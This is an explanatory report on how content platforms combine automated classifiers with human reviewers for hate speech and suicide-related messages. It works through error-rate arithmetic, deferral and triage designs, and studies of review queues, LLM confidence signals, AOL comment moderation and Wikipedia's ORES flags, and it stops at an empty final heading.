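# Human review of machine-flagged hate speech and suicide-related messages

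## How classifiers and human reviewers are combined

Social media companies, health providers, schools and AI companies use software to scan people's messages for hate speech and signs that the writer may be suicidal. Many also employ reviewers to check the messages the software flags. They divide the work this way mainly because there are too many messages for people to read. On a single day in September 2022, users of Twitter (now X) published 375 million public tweets and retweets. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label a sample from that day and estimated that about 225,000 original tweets in eight major languages were hateful. Reading the whole day's output at a minute per tweet would take more than six million hours. Software can score all of it, but it makes mistakes that a person would often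 catch. The number of mistakes reviewers actually catch depends on which messages they see and when they see them.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a program that scores each message by how likely it is to belong to a category, such as hate speech or suicidal intent. The operator picks a threshold, and every message that scores above it is flagged for attention. Deciding what to do with a flagged message is a separate step. For example, Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is hate speech, and separate enforcement software that deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a reviewer.

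The meaning of a message can depend on its context, as two invented examples show. "They should all be sent back where they came from" is hate speech if it refers to migrants, under the codebook that Tonneau and colleagues based on Twitter's policy, which covers calls to remove a protected group from public life. It isn't hate speech if it refers to a delivery of faulty shoes, and it could also come from a woman repeating what a stranger shouted at her on the bus. "Three more hours of this and I'll kill myself" could come from a bored office worker or from someone who means it.

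If the classifier flags the complaint about shoes, that is a false positive, a harmless message with a flag. If it passes over a sincere "three more hours", that is a false negative. Recall is the share of relevant messages that the classifier catches (medical papers call it sensitivity), and specificity is the share of harmless messages that it correctly leaves alone. Precision, or positive predictive value in medical papers, is the share of flags that are correct. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all messages that belong to the category before any filtering:

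precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

If users write 1,000,000 posts and 1% of them break the rules, a classifier with 90% recall and 95% specificity flags 9,000 of the 10,000 violations. It also flags 5% of the 990,000 harmless posts, or 49,500. At a minute each, reviewers need 975 hours to read all 58,500 flagged posts, and only 15% of the flags are correct. Raising the threshold until recall is 60% and specificity is 99.5% reduces the flags to 10,950, which take 182.5 hours to read, and 55% of them are correct. But the number of violations that go unflagged rises from 1,000 to 4,000.

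Even with a specificity of 95%, most flags are wrong here because harmless posts outnumber violations 99 to 1, and real base rates can be lower still. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29% of tweets are hateful, averaged across languages. At that base rate, the looser threshold would produce about 52,500 flags, 5% of them correct. Reviewers would have only a tenth fewer posts to read than at a base rate of 1%, although there would be 71% fewer violations. No classifier the researchers tested had a threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model since superseded, reached high recall only with very low precision. Much of the difficulty came from tweets that were abusive but did not attack a protected group.

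A similar problem arises with suicide-related messages. Burnap, Colombo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter*, collected tweets containing phrases such as "kill myself", added some that named people whose suicides the press had reported, and asked crowd workers to classify a sample. The workers saw possible suicidal intent in 13% of the tweets and flippant use of the words in 30%, so even after a keyword search, flippant tweets were more than twice as common as worrying ones.

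### Four arrangements

In review before action, nothing happens to a flagged message or its author until a person agrees with the flag. The reviewer can dismiss false positives, such as the post about shoes, before they do any harm. She can do nothing about a sincere "three more hours" that scored below the threshold, because it never reaches her. While a real threat waits in her queue, other people can still read it.

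In review after action, the machine removes a post or suspends an account first, and a person checks later, either because the user appeals or because the company samples its own decisions. This too corrects false positives, but only after the user has faced the consequences, and appeals help only the users who file them. Sampling unflagged posts can also find false negatives, but it is slow. In the example, the looser threshold leaves 941,500 posts unflagged, including 1,000 violations, so a reviewer would need nearly 16 hours on average to find one. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", with people still making the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. The improvements it reports come from Meta's own early tests and concern scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, not hate speech or suicide.

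Under deferral, the classifier decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person. It uses two thresholds, acting on posts that score above the upper one, taking no action on those below the lower one, and sending those in between to reviewers. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described the upper half of such a scheme, in which software removed near-certain cases automatically and queued less certain ones for reviewers. On a November 2024 page, Meta gave unclear sentiment, complex language and context-dependent images as reasons for involving a person. Deferral can correct both kinds of error, but only between the thresholds. Reviewers don't see the mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence, and the woman's post about the bus could easily be one.

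Language models complicate this because they may return a verdict without a score, as GPT-5.1 did in the Twitter study, leaving no score band to use. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes using signs of uncertainty to estimate whether the model's verdict is likely to be wrong, and weighing the cost of a mistake against the cost of a reviewer before escalating.

In triage, software sets only the order in which people review posts. Meta ranks posts by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules, and its *How technology helps prioritize review* lists posts related to suicide among those that reviewers should see first. Triage changes only waiting times if reviewers finish the queue, but any violation they don't reach is in effect a false negative. Researchers at Google and its unit Jigsaw have a formula for systems whose reviewers can read only a limited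 share of comments.

A classifier needs less accuracy to rank posts for human review than to make the final decision. Tonneau and colleagues found that the top 3.2% of tweets by classifier score contained about half of all hateful tweets, although the scores were too crude to be used for decisions on their own. They then simulated a queue ranked by predicted hatefulness and early engagement, in which each moderator read 100 tweets an hour and three moderators reviewed each tweet. With the number of moderators that the platform reported in 2023, the simulated review prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% of it in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Both figures assume that moderators act soon after a tweet is posted, which is difficult when tweets wait in a queue.

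Large companies combine these arrangements. The same platform may remove one post automatically, hold another for a reviewer and consider an appeal about a third.

### What a reviewer may know that a classifier does not

A reviewer who opens the whole thread can see that the woman on the bus is reporting abuse. That matters because platform rules often depend on what the author meant. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) compares such rules with the data and models that researchers build to detect abuse. Instagram, for instance, may allow users to share hate speech to challenge it, if they make their intent clear. TikTok's definition of hate speech covers content that "intends to or does attack" people on the basis of protected attributes.

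The training data seldom capture any of this. Of 42 papers that introduced datasets of abusive posts, 20 mentioned intent in their instructions to annotators and 15 gave annotators context, such as the surrounding conversation. Three did both and also had annotators identify whom the post targeted. Data about the user, the most common kind of contextual information, appeared in only 16 of 168 papers on detection methods. Wang and colleagues give the example of ToxicBERT, a classifier that labels a complaint about unwashed dishes as a threat because the speaker jokes about killing someone. A classifier trained on sentences without context, each with a yes-or-no label, has little information to help it distinguish the man who shouted on the bus from the woman who quotes him.

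A human reviewer can also misjudge a flagged message. A reviewer who sees only the sentence is in much the same position as the classifier, and people misread one another even in ordinary conversation. In *iSarcasm* (2019), a dataset of tweets whose own writers marked which ones were sarcastic, outside annotators recovered the writers' labels with an F-score of 0.616 (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). The trained annotators in the Twitter study, who sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, reached a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

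Studies of suicide-related messages often report better agreement, but in some, annotators answer an easier question or label easier messages. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, staff reached a kappa of 0.82, but they could look at the app and the surrounding messages, and they judged only whether an entry was about suicide at all, jokes included. In *Beyond text*, a study of Reddit posts, two annotators disagreed on 4 of 176 posts, but the researchers left out cases whose intent was unclear from context. Burnap and colleagues discarded every tweet on which fewer than three in four annotators agreed. Deferral would send these excluded messages to a reviewer.

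### What review does to the numbers

If reviewers who are right 90% of the time check the flags from the looser threshold before the system acts, they uphold 8,100 of the 9,000 correct flags and 4,950 of the 49,500 wrong ones. The system then acts on 13,050 posts, and precision rises from 15% to 62%. Recall falls from 90% to 81%, which is the classifier's recall multiplied by the share of correct flags that reviewers uphold (0.9 × 0.9). Review at this stage cannot raise recall, because reviewers see only the posts that the classifier flagged.

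| Arrangement | Correct actions | Wrong actions | Missed violations | Precision | Recall | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold, no review | 9,000 | 49,500 | 1,000 | 15% | 90% | 0 |
| Looser threshold, review before action | 8,100 | 4,950 | 1,900 | 62% | 81% | 975 |
| Stricter threshold, no review | 6,000 | 4,950 | 4,000 | 55% | 60% | 0 |
| Stricter threshold, review before action | 5,400 | 495 | 4,600 | 92% | 54% | 182.5 |

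The looser threshold with review and the stricter one without it each produce 4,950 wrong actions. The system with review catches 2,100 more violations but requires 975 hours of reading, or about 28 minutes per additional violation. That much work may be worthwhile for threats but not for petty insults.

The 90% figure for reviewers can be compared with one in *300,000 Facebook Content Moderation Mistakes Daily, Report Says*, where Koetsier reports an admission by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. That figure is old and second-hand, and it combines posts wrongly removed with posts wrongly left up. If three reviewers, each right 90% of the time, vote on each flag and err independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. This raises precision to 86% and recall to 87%, but takes three times the hours.

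The shakier assumption is that reviewers' errors do not depend on the classifier's score. The table uses the same 90% for every flag at both thresholds, but a harmless post that scores very high probably looks bad to a person as well. Face recognition provides a test. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, most of them different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as a match. The volunteers wrongly accepted under 10% of the false matches from the lower security setting and over 20% of those from the strictest. They did not see the algorithm's verdict, so deference to the machine cannot explain the difference. They also failed to accept a third of the true matches, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

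The effect found with faces may not be the same size for posts. But an effect in the same direction is plausible for hate speech, because many of the highest-scoring tweets in the Twitter study were abusive without being hateful, and people also disagree about that boundary. If reviewers upheld 20% of the wrong flags at the stricter threshold instead of 10%, wrong actions in the table's last row would double to 990 and precision would drop from 92% to 85%. Working reviewers also often see what the machine decided, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, could increase their errors further.

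### The costs of errors

The table gives equal weight to errors that cause different kinds of harm. Wrongly removing a post silences its author for a while, which is worse if she was reporting abuse, but the platform can restore the post. A missed threat may come before an assault. A needless police visit to someone who was joking cannot be undone on appeal. A missed suicidal message may have been the last chance to help. The systematic review *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* weighs unnecessary interventions and breaches of privacy against lost chances of timely support.

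The threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Without review, moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one catches 3,000 more violations but wrongly acts on 44,550 more harmless posts, about 15 for each violation. The looser threshold is therefore better only if a miss is at least about 15 times as bad as a wrong action. That is hard to defend for rude comments but much easier for suicidal messages, where the developers of one American telehealth company's system weighted a miss 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. The harm of a false alarm also depends on what the flag triggers. Sending a message to a trained reader takes a minute and some of the sender's privacy, whereas sending out the police does far more harm, so an operator needs to decide what a flag will trigger before choosing a threshold.

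### Accuracy, speed and outcomes

People make three different claims for human review, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Researchers most directly test the claim that people and software together make the right decision more often than software alone. All the figures in the table measure this kind of accuracy. The standard for accuracy can be weak, because the "right" decision is often just another label. *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data*, a scoping review of 136 machine-learning studies, found that they mostly relied on stand-ins for a diagnosis, commonly labels from the platform or community where a user posted, and that few checked their results against clinical assessments.

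Human review before action delays the response, while triage can shorten the wait for the most urgent messages without making any decision more accurate. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), a study of a smaller social network, treats labels that appear within seconds as probably automated and labels that take hours or days as a sign of substantial human oversight. Because the study infers human involvement from the delay, it cannot also measure how much delay human review causes.

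Accuracy does not measure outcomes for people, such as whether the targets of hate suffer less, whether a suicidal person gets help and survives, or whether a false alarm leaves someone worse off. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* distinguishes suicidal thoughts, plans, attempts and deaths, and cautions against treating a model that recognises suicidal language as one that predicts an attempt. A reviewer who concludes that "three more hours" was sincere may be right. But someone would still have to follow up people who received a phone call or police visit, and compare them with similar people who did not, to learn whether the intervention makes the writer safer.

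## Choosing which comments people review: an experiment by Jigsaw and Google

A platform whose reviewers can read only one comment in twenty can send them the comments that look worst or the ones its classifier is least sure about. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared these two rules in a simulation by researchers at Google and its unit Jigsaw. Their models are old now, but their formula for the value of a reviewer's time applies to any classifier, including the language models that platforms have since adopted.

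### Two rules for filling the queue

The researchers trained and first tested their models on about 200,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, written between 2004 and 2015. They then ran the models on about a million reader comments from some 50 English-language news sites. About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments were toxic, compared with 2.5% of the news comments. Platforms often do something similar when they train a model on clean data and then use it on messier material about other subjects.

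A model gives each comment a probability p of being toxic. A simulated moderator reads a fixed share, α, of all comments and always labels them correctly. The researchers varied α from 0.1% to 20%. The remaining comments keep the model's label, so this is a form of deferral.

Under score-based review, the moderator gets the comments with the highest score p. Under uncertainty-based review, she gets those with the highest p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. For example, if three comments have scores of 0.97, 0.55 and 0.10, score-based review ranks them in that order. Their values of p(1 − p) are about 0.03, 0.25 and 0.09, so uncertainty-based review ranks the 0.55 comment first, the 0.10 comment second and the 0.97 comment last.

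That order makes sense if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that 97% of the comments scored 0.97 are toxic, and so on. A model that labels everything above 0.5 as toxic then misclassifies 3% of the comments scored 0.97, 45% of those scored 0.55 and 10% of those scored 0.10. Uncertainty-based review therefore starts with the comments the model is most likely to have misclassified.

But it only works if the model can act alone on the comment scored 0.97. If people had to review comments before any action was taken, the same rule would leave the worst comments online while reviewers worked on borderline ones. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest using a mixture of high scores and high uncertainty in that case. Reviewers would also find mistakes to correct among the highest-scoring posts. In the Twitter study, for example, Tonneau and colleagues report that 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by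 hate score were abusive but not hateful.

### What a review is worth

A reviewer who never errs improves the result only when she reads a comment that the model had wrong. Kivlichan and colleagues call the share of such comments among those she reads the review efficiency. It follows that

combined accuracy = model accuracy + α × review efficiency

Suppose a model judges a million comments with 95% accuracy, so it makes 50,000 mistakes, and reviewers can read 5% of the comments, also 50,000. With a review efficiency of 40%, they correct 20,000 mistakes and accuracy rises to 97%. With an efficiency of 10%, they correct 5,000 and accuracy reaches only 95.5%. At a minute per comment, the reading takes about 833 hours in both cases, so reviewers correct 24 mistakes an hour at 40% efficiency and six at 10%. Picking comments at random would give an efficiency of 5%, the model's overall error rate,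 and an accuracy of 95.25%.

The share α can vary widely within one company. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a review queue in which about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure to hateful tweets in German, while a comparable effect in Arabic required at least ten times as many. With the staff Twitter reported, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were effectively unmoderated.

### Which rule did better

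The models performed worse when moved from Wikipedia to news comments. A standard version of BERT, an early Google language model, had an AUROC of 0.973 on Wikipedia and 0.780 on the news sites. AUROC is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. But BERT's accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.3%, because harmless comments, which are easier to classify correctly, made up a larger share of the news comments. A program that passed every news comment would have been about 97.5% accurate. The researchers therefore preferred AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds.

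Uncertainty-based review usually did better on those measures. The researchers report that it raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, AUROC by about 0.01 and the area under the precision–recall curve by about 0.05. By the formula, a 30-point gain in efficiency adds 0.03 percentage points of accuracy if reviewers read 0.1% of comments, 0.3 points if they read 1%, and 1.5 points if they read 5%.

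However, uncertainty-based review did not do better at every capacity. The table shows the range of α over which it did, for models with standard training.

| Measure | Wikipedia comments | News comments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's errors corrected | up to about 15% | up to about 2% |
| Accuracy of the best combined system | up to about 10% | up to about 5% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | up to about 10% | all capacities tested |
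| AUROC | all capacities tested | all capacities tested |

Kivlichan and colleagues think score-based review catches up because the models raise false alarms more often than they miss toxic comments. Once reviewers have time to review most of the comments the model flags as toxic, they can correct most of the false alarms. Toxic comments are rarer on the news sites, so reviewers reach that point sooner.

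Poor calibration probably contributes too. If the scores were well calibrated, score-based review could never correct more errors than review based on p(1 − p), which would already rank comments by their chance of being wrong. The models with standard training were overconfident. Models trained with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, were less overconfident, and with them score-based review no longer overtook p(1 − p) review in efficiency on news comments.

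On Wikipedia comments, switching from score-based to uncertainty-based review improved AUROC more than any change of model. But training with focal loss alone improved accuracy as much as having a perfect moderator read 10% of comments. A company short of reviewers may therefore gain as much from retraining its classifier as from reordering its review queue.

Each rule misses some kinds of mistakes. Score-based review mostly prevents the removal of harmless comments, and it finds few toxic comments that the model let through. Uncertainty-based review covers comments on both sides of the threshold but, like other forms of deferral, misses errors the model makes with high confidence. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that reclaimed slurs and replies to abuse can lead to such errors, because a model may rely too heavily on particular words.

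### When reviewers make mistakes

The simulated moderator is always right, and the authors call this a simplifying assumption. Suppose instead that reviewers misjudge a share e of the comments they read. Before review, the model was wrong about a share of those comments equal to the review efficiency. Afterwards, the share that is wrong is e. The gain is the difference, and the formula becomes

combined accuracy = model accuracy + α × (review efficiency − e)

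Kivlichan and colleagues do not give this version, which is derived from their formula. It shows that review can make decisions worse. In the example with 95% accuracy and 5% review, if the efficiency is 10% and the reviewers' error rate is 15%, the number of wrong decisions among the 50,000 reviewed comments rises from 5,000 to 7,500, and accuracy falls from 95% to 94.75%. With an efficiency of 40%, the same reviewers would raise accuracy to 96.25%. If Facebook's moderators erred in more than one case in ten, as Zuckerberg admitted, they would lower accuracy at any efficiency of 10% or less.

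Adding reviewers to check more comments can also lower accuracy. Each additional batch normally contains fewer of the model's mistakes than the last, but reviewers keep making their own. If the scores are calibrated and reviewers err on 15% of comments whatever the score, only comments scored between 0.15 and 0.85 are worth sending to them, because the model errs less often than they do on the rest.

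Reviewers probably make more errors on some comments than on others, which could weaken the case for uncertainty-based review. Kivlichan and colleagues distinguish two sources of model uncertainty. The first is a lack of knowledge, for instance when a comment contains a misspelling or a new word that was absent from the training data. A person can often resolve this quickly. The second is disagreement among people about whether the comment is toxic, which more training data can't remove. The score p(1 − p) combines the two. A queue of uncertain comments may therefore have both a high review efficiency and a high e, but a simulation with a perfect moderator only captures the efficiency.

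### When comments wait in a queue

The simulated moderator also answers immediately, whereas real comments wait in a queue. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) presents a mathematical model that includes this wait. The paper cites Facebook figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts a month for each reviewer.

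In the model, posts arrive one at a time, and the algorithm's only information about each post is its type, meaning features such as the words it contains. The algorithm provisionally keeps or removes each new post and decides whether to put it in the review queue. Whenever a reviewer is free, the algorithm picks the next post from the queue. The provisional decision stands until a reviewer reverses it, so a harmful post that stays up does damage in every period it waits. After a set lifetime, people stop viewing the post and review no longer matters.

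Lykouris and Weng have two objections to the fixed thresholds that platforms commonly use to decide which posts to send to reviewers. One is that a post's average harm is a poor guide to whether it needs review. Suppose all posts of one type are mild insults that each do 0.1 units of harm per period. They are close to the border between harmless and harmful, but removing them is always right, so reviewers can't improve the decision. Suppose posts of another type quote slurs. Nine in ten report abuse and do 5 units of good each, while one in ten is an attack that does 10 units of harm. These posts do much more good than harm on average, so the algorithm keeps them all. Averaged over all posts of this type, the attacks do 1 unit of harm per post per period. Reviewing these posts would help more, but a threshold based on average harm would select the mild insults instead.

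Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to the length of the queue. When many borderline posts arrive together, the queue overflows, and on quiet days, reviewers could check posts that fall outside the thresholds. Average capacity can be very misleading. Lykouris and Weng describe an extreme case in which all the posts arrive before any reviewer is on duty, and the reviewers start only after the posts' lifetimes have ended. No post is reviewed in time, even though there may be enough reviewers in total.

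Their own rule estimates the expected harm from a wrong decision about a post over the post's lifetime. It adds the post to the review queue only if this harm, after weighting, is larger than the number of posts of the same type already waiting. As the queue grows, a post therefore has to be riskier to get in. Reviewers then take the next post from the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how long each type takes to review.

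The guarantee concerns regret, the average loss per period beyond that of an ideal system with the same limited reviewers but no waiting. If the algorithm works without reviewers, or leaves everything to them, regret can grow at least in proportion to the longest lifetime of a post, ℓ. Under the proposed rule, it grows at most in proportion to √(Kℓ), where K is the number of types. If posts attract readers for four times as long, the bound for the proposed rule doubles, while regret under the simpler policies can quadruple. In general, no policy without randomisation can do better than √ℓ. These results leave out constants, so a platform can't use them to decide how many reviewers to hire. They also assume, like the Jigsaw experiment, that reviewers are always right.

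*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a later paper on language models and congested reviewers, objects that the benchmark treats every admitted post as reviewed immediately. The paper instead compares its algorithm with the best policy that faces the same queue, and counts the costs of waiting and of review. Regret measured this way is a loss that a better policy could have avoided.

### Learning only from reviewed posts

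Platforms also use reviewers' decisions to train their classifiers. This makes long queues more harmful, because the algorithm keeps using its old estimates for similar posts until the decisions arrive. Sending more posts for review doesn't necessarily help, because it eventually produces more labels but also lengthens the wait for each one.

Posts that nobody reviews get no labels, and they are not a random sample. With the looser threshold from the earlier example of a million posts, 15% of the flagged posts broke the rules, against about 0.1% of the rest. If a classifier were trained only on the flagged posts, violations would be 15 times as common in its training data as on the platform. The data would also include none of the 1,000 violations that were not flagged. If users invent a coded slur and the classifier scores it as harmless, no reviewer sees it, so no label corrects the score.

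A common remedy in machine learning is optimism, which here means assuming that reviewing a poorly understood type of post will prove as useful as the evidence allows. Lykouris and Weng prove that this can fail, because an optimistic rule considers only how a review would affect the current post and ignores how the label could help with later ones. They add a priority queue, holding at most one post at a time, for posts whose labels would help the algorithm decide whether to keep or remove a type. This adds a term proportional to Kℓ/√T to the guarantee, where T is the number of periods. The term represents the loss from learning and shrinks as labels accumulate, while the loss from congestion remains.

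A platform could instead set aside some reviewers to label random posts. Lykouris and Weng think this wastes capacity, because those reviewers can't help when the main queue is long. But this approach is simple, and it would show how often each type of violation occurs.

### Deferral with large language models

Uncertainty-based review needs a numerical measure of how unsure the model is. With a language model, the operator can read the probabilities it assigns to "flag" and "don't flag", ask it to state its confidence, or run several copies and see whether they agree. Some companies hide the probabilities, so stated confidence is then the easiest signal to get. Recent experiments suggest that stated confidence is useful in combination with other signals but not reliable enough to decide by itself which cases people review.

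In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks to six general-purpose, open-weight language models. Each model decided whether to flag the item and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. All six were overconfident. Their stated confidence was closer to their accuracy than their internal probabilities were, although a ten-point scale ranks items only coarsely. When Hu set aside the least confident half of the verdicts, the error rate on the other half fell for every model, but by very different amounts.

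Overconfidence matters less if reviewers have a fixed capacity. Hu found that rescaling each model's probabilities by a single number reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 and left the order of the items unchanged. A platform that always reviews the least certain 5% would therefore send reviewers the same items before and after rescaling. The platform needs the model's mistakes to be near the top of the review list, and good calibration doesn't ensure that. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of the harmful items and was second worst at putting its mistakes among its less certain verdicts.

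*LLM Performance Predictors*, most of whose authors work at the firm Zefr, uses a small statistical model to estimate the risk that a language model's verdict is wrong. It combines the language model's output probabilities, its stated confidence and an option to answer that the evidence or the policy was unclear. The researchers tested it on texts about hate, self-harm, sex and violence, in a test set where each language model made 150 errors in about 900 decisions. For GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model since superseded, the best single signal sent 331 cases to people, while the combined method sent 148. Judging by the published F-scores, 117 and 105 of these were real errors. The share of reviewed cases that were real errors therefore doubled from 35% to 71%, but the combined method missed 12 more errors.

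Leaving out the models' stated confidence raised the measured cost by about 5–15%, and leaving out their output probabilities usually raised it more. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more confident without making their confidence more accurate.

However, the savings in the paper look too large. It reports that the cost for GPT-4o mini fell from $132 with the best single signal to $38. The cost formula adds the price of each error that slips through and subtracts the price of each error that a reviewer catches, so it counts every catch twice. The researchers priced a review at about 64% of the price of a mistake, which they based on customers lost. At those prices, sending cases to a person saves money only if the model is wrong in more than 64% of them. By the same calculation from the F-scores, only two of the seven models tested on text reached that level. A platform that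 put a higher price on mistakes could justify review even if the model were wrong in a much smaller share of the cases sent.

An experiment with human reviewers gives a rough check on the formula for fallible reviewers. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), three copies of GPT-4o voted on 171 possible cases of hate speech, and the 28 on which they disagreed went to graduate students from other countries. GPT-4o alone was right on about 43% of those 28 cases, and the students on about 75%. Review efficiency was therefore about 57% and e about 25%. With 16% of cases reviewed, the formula gives a gain of about five percentage points, or nine cases. The students never saw another 31 cases, about two-thirds of GPT-4o's mistakes, because all three copies had agreed on the wrong answer.

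Confident errors can also spread from language models to the cheaper classifiers that companies train on the models' labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared classifiers for hate speech on TikTok. When people had labelled the training data, the classifiers made 2–14% of their errors with confidence above 0.9. The range was 11–30% with labels from a GPT model and 21–39% with labels from Qwen, a Chinese model. Some of these classifiers made fewer errors in total, but uncertainty-based review would find a smaller share of them.

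*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found confidence useful for selecting cases with a model called Jev but less reliable with one called Laya. Because the value of confidence varies by model, an operator has to test it on labelled examples from its own platform, and repeat the test when changing models.

A platform also has to decide what reviewers are for. The experiments so far count a review as useful if it corrects a mistake, but a platform may also want people to decide the posts on which reasonable people disagree. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) defines the cases for review as the quarter of posts on which human annotators disagree most, and tests whether disagreement among several language models can find them. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) examined ratings from Civil Comments, the same collection of news comments that Kivlichan and colleagues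 used, and found that a model can be more confident where people disagree more. Satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language are then the least likely to reach a reviewer if people review only the posts a model is unsure about.

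## How reviewers judge flagged material: news comments and Wikipedia

On a real site, the company's moderators, its software and its readers may disagree about which comments are acceptable, whereas simulations of review assume that every comment has a correct label. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how all three judged the same comments from the American news portal AOL, which uses OpenWeb's comment system.

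### Three verdicts on ten comments

The software had either published each comment at once and sent it to a paid moderator to check, or held it until a moderator approved it. Either way, one moderator made the final decision. OpenWeb later emailed a survey to registered users, and 863 of them judged whether each comment should stay on the site. They saw only the comment's text, without the thread or the article's headline, and did not know what the software or the moderator had decided.

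The analysis covers ten comments, two each for violence, doxxing (exposing someone's private information), hate speech, sexual explicitness and personal attacks. The software had published seven and the moderators approved five. Users chose to leave a comment up in 66% of their 8,588 decisions.

Users agreed with the software in 65% of decisions (a kappa of 0.19) and with the moderators in 54% (0.09). The software and the moderators agreed on six of the ten comments, including both violent comments and both personal attacks. These are the other four:

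| Comment | Software | Moderator | Users who would publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doxxing | published | blocked | 78% |
| Sexually explicit | published | blocked | 67% |
| Hate speech | published | blocked | 58% |
| Hate speech | held | approved | 50% |

The software and the moderators disagreed on both hate speech comments, in opposite directions. Users' greater agreement with the software comes entirely from the four comments on which the software and moderators disagreed, since the two made the same decisions on the other six. Surveying more users wouldn't make the result more general, and a different set of ten comments could reverse it. For this reason, Barnoy treats the patterns by category as descriptive. OpenWeb ran the survey itself, and the study could not include comments that the software had filtered out before anyone reviewed them.

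Barnoy does not take any of the three as the correct answer. Moderators apply the company's rules and have to consider its legal and commercial risks, while users report what they would tolerate. Whether review helped depends on the standard used. If the moderators' decisions count as correct, the software made four mistakes and review corrected them all. If the correct decision is whatever most users wanted, Barnoy's figures imply that the software again made four mistakes but the moderators made six, because three of their four changes went against the majority. In the formula for gains from review, the moderators' error rate would be 0% by the first standard and 60% by the second. Two of those majorities were below 51%, so the users' standard is uncertain too.

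The users' reasons help explain the gap. In 38% of their decisions to publish, they said the comment was not toxic, and in another 35% they said it was toxic but not enough to justify removal. A platform that asks people only whether a comment is toxic and removes those they call toxic would therefore remove many comments that the same people would leave up.

### What a flag does on Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, editors who check recent changes can turn on coloured flags for suspicious edits. A model called ORES estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". The editor then decides whether to revert the edit, which restores the earlier version of the page. Damage includes vandalism and spam as well as abuse, so this is evidence about flags in general rather than about hate speech.

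*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) compares edits whose scores fell just above and just below each threshold. Comparing all flagged edits with all unflagged ones would reveal little about the flag itself, because the flagged edits are worse to begin with. If the threshold is 0.50, an edit scored 0.501 is hardly worse than one scored 0.499, but only the first gets a flag. A sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is therefore probably due to the flag. This method, a regression discontinuity design, fails if editors can fine-tune their scores or if something else changes at the threshold. The data come from 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. An edit counted as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours.

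The table gives the modelled share of edits reverted just below and just above two of the thresholds on the English edition.

| Flag | All editors | Unregistered editors | Registered editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 6% → 17% | 13.5% → 19.2% | 4.6% → 14.3% |
| Orange | 25% → 47% | 33.5% → 50.2% | 15.5% → 44.5% |

A yellow flag roughly tripled the chance that someone would revert an edit, compared with unflagged edits of practically the same quality. A red flag raised that chance only from about 73% to 80%, because editors already reverted most of those edits without it.

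A flag could increase reverts by leading editors to check edits that nobody would otherwise have opened, which would catch more damage. It could also sway editors who were already reading an edit, which could make them revert good ones. The study's design can't separate these two effects. As a partial check, the researchers counted how often a third person undid the revert. For unregistered editors, this share fell slightly, from 3.1% to 2.8% of reverts with an orange flag and from 3.3% to 2.9% with a red one. The additional reverts were thus no more contested than the others, although the third person may have seen the same flag.

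The flags also reduced the difference in how editors treated registered and unregistered people. Unregistered people appear under their IP address, and other editors tend to be suspicious of them. Just below the orange threshold, editors reverted unregistered people's edits more than twice as often as registered people's, although ORES scored the edits about the same. Just above it, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to less than 6, because reverts of registered people's edits rose more than reverts of unregistered people's edits. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also found that ORES was biased against unregistered editors, so treating edits with equal scores equally would still be unfair to them.

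The result does not hold for every group. Registered editors without a profile page are often newcomers. Just below the yellow threshold, 5.6% of their edits were reverted, compared with 4.0% for editors with a page. Just above it, the shares were 18.1% and 7.4%, so the flag widened the gap. The red flag also had a slightly stronger effect on unregistered editors than on registered ones, although bots that automatically revert edits on some Wikipedias make the results at that threshold less reliable.

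### Automation bias

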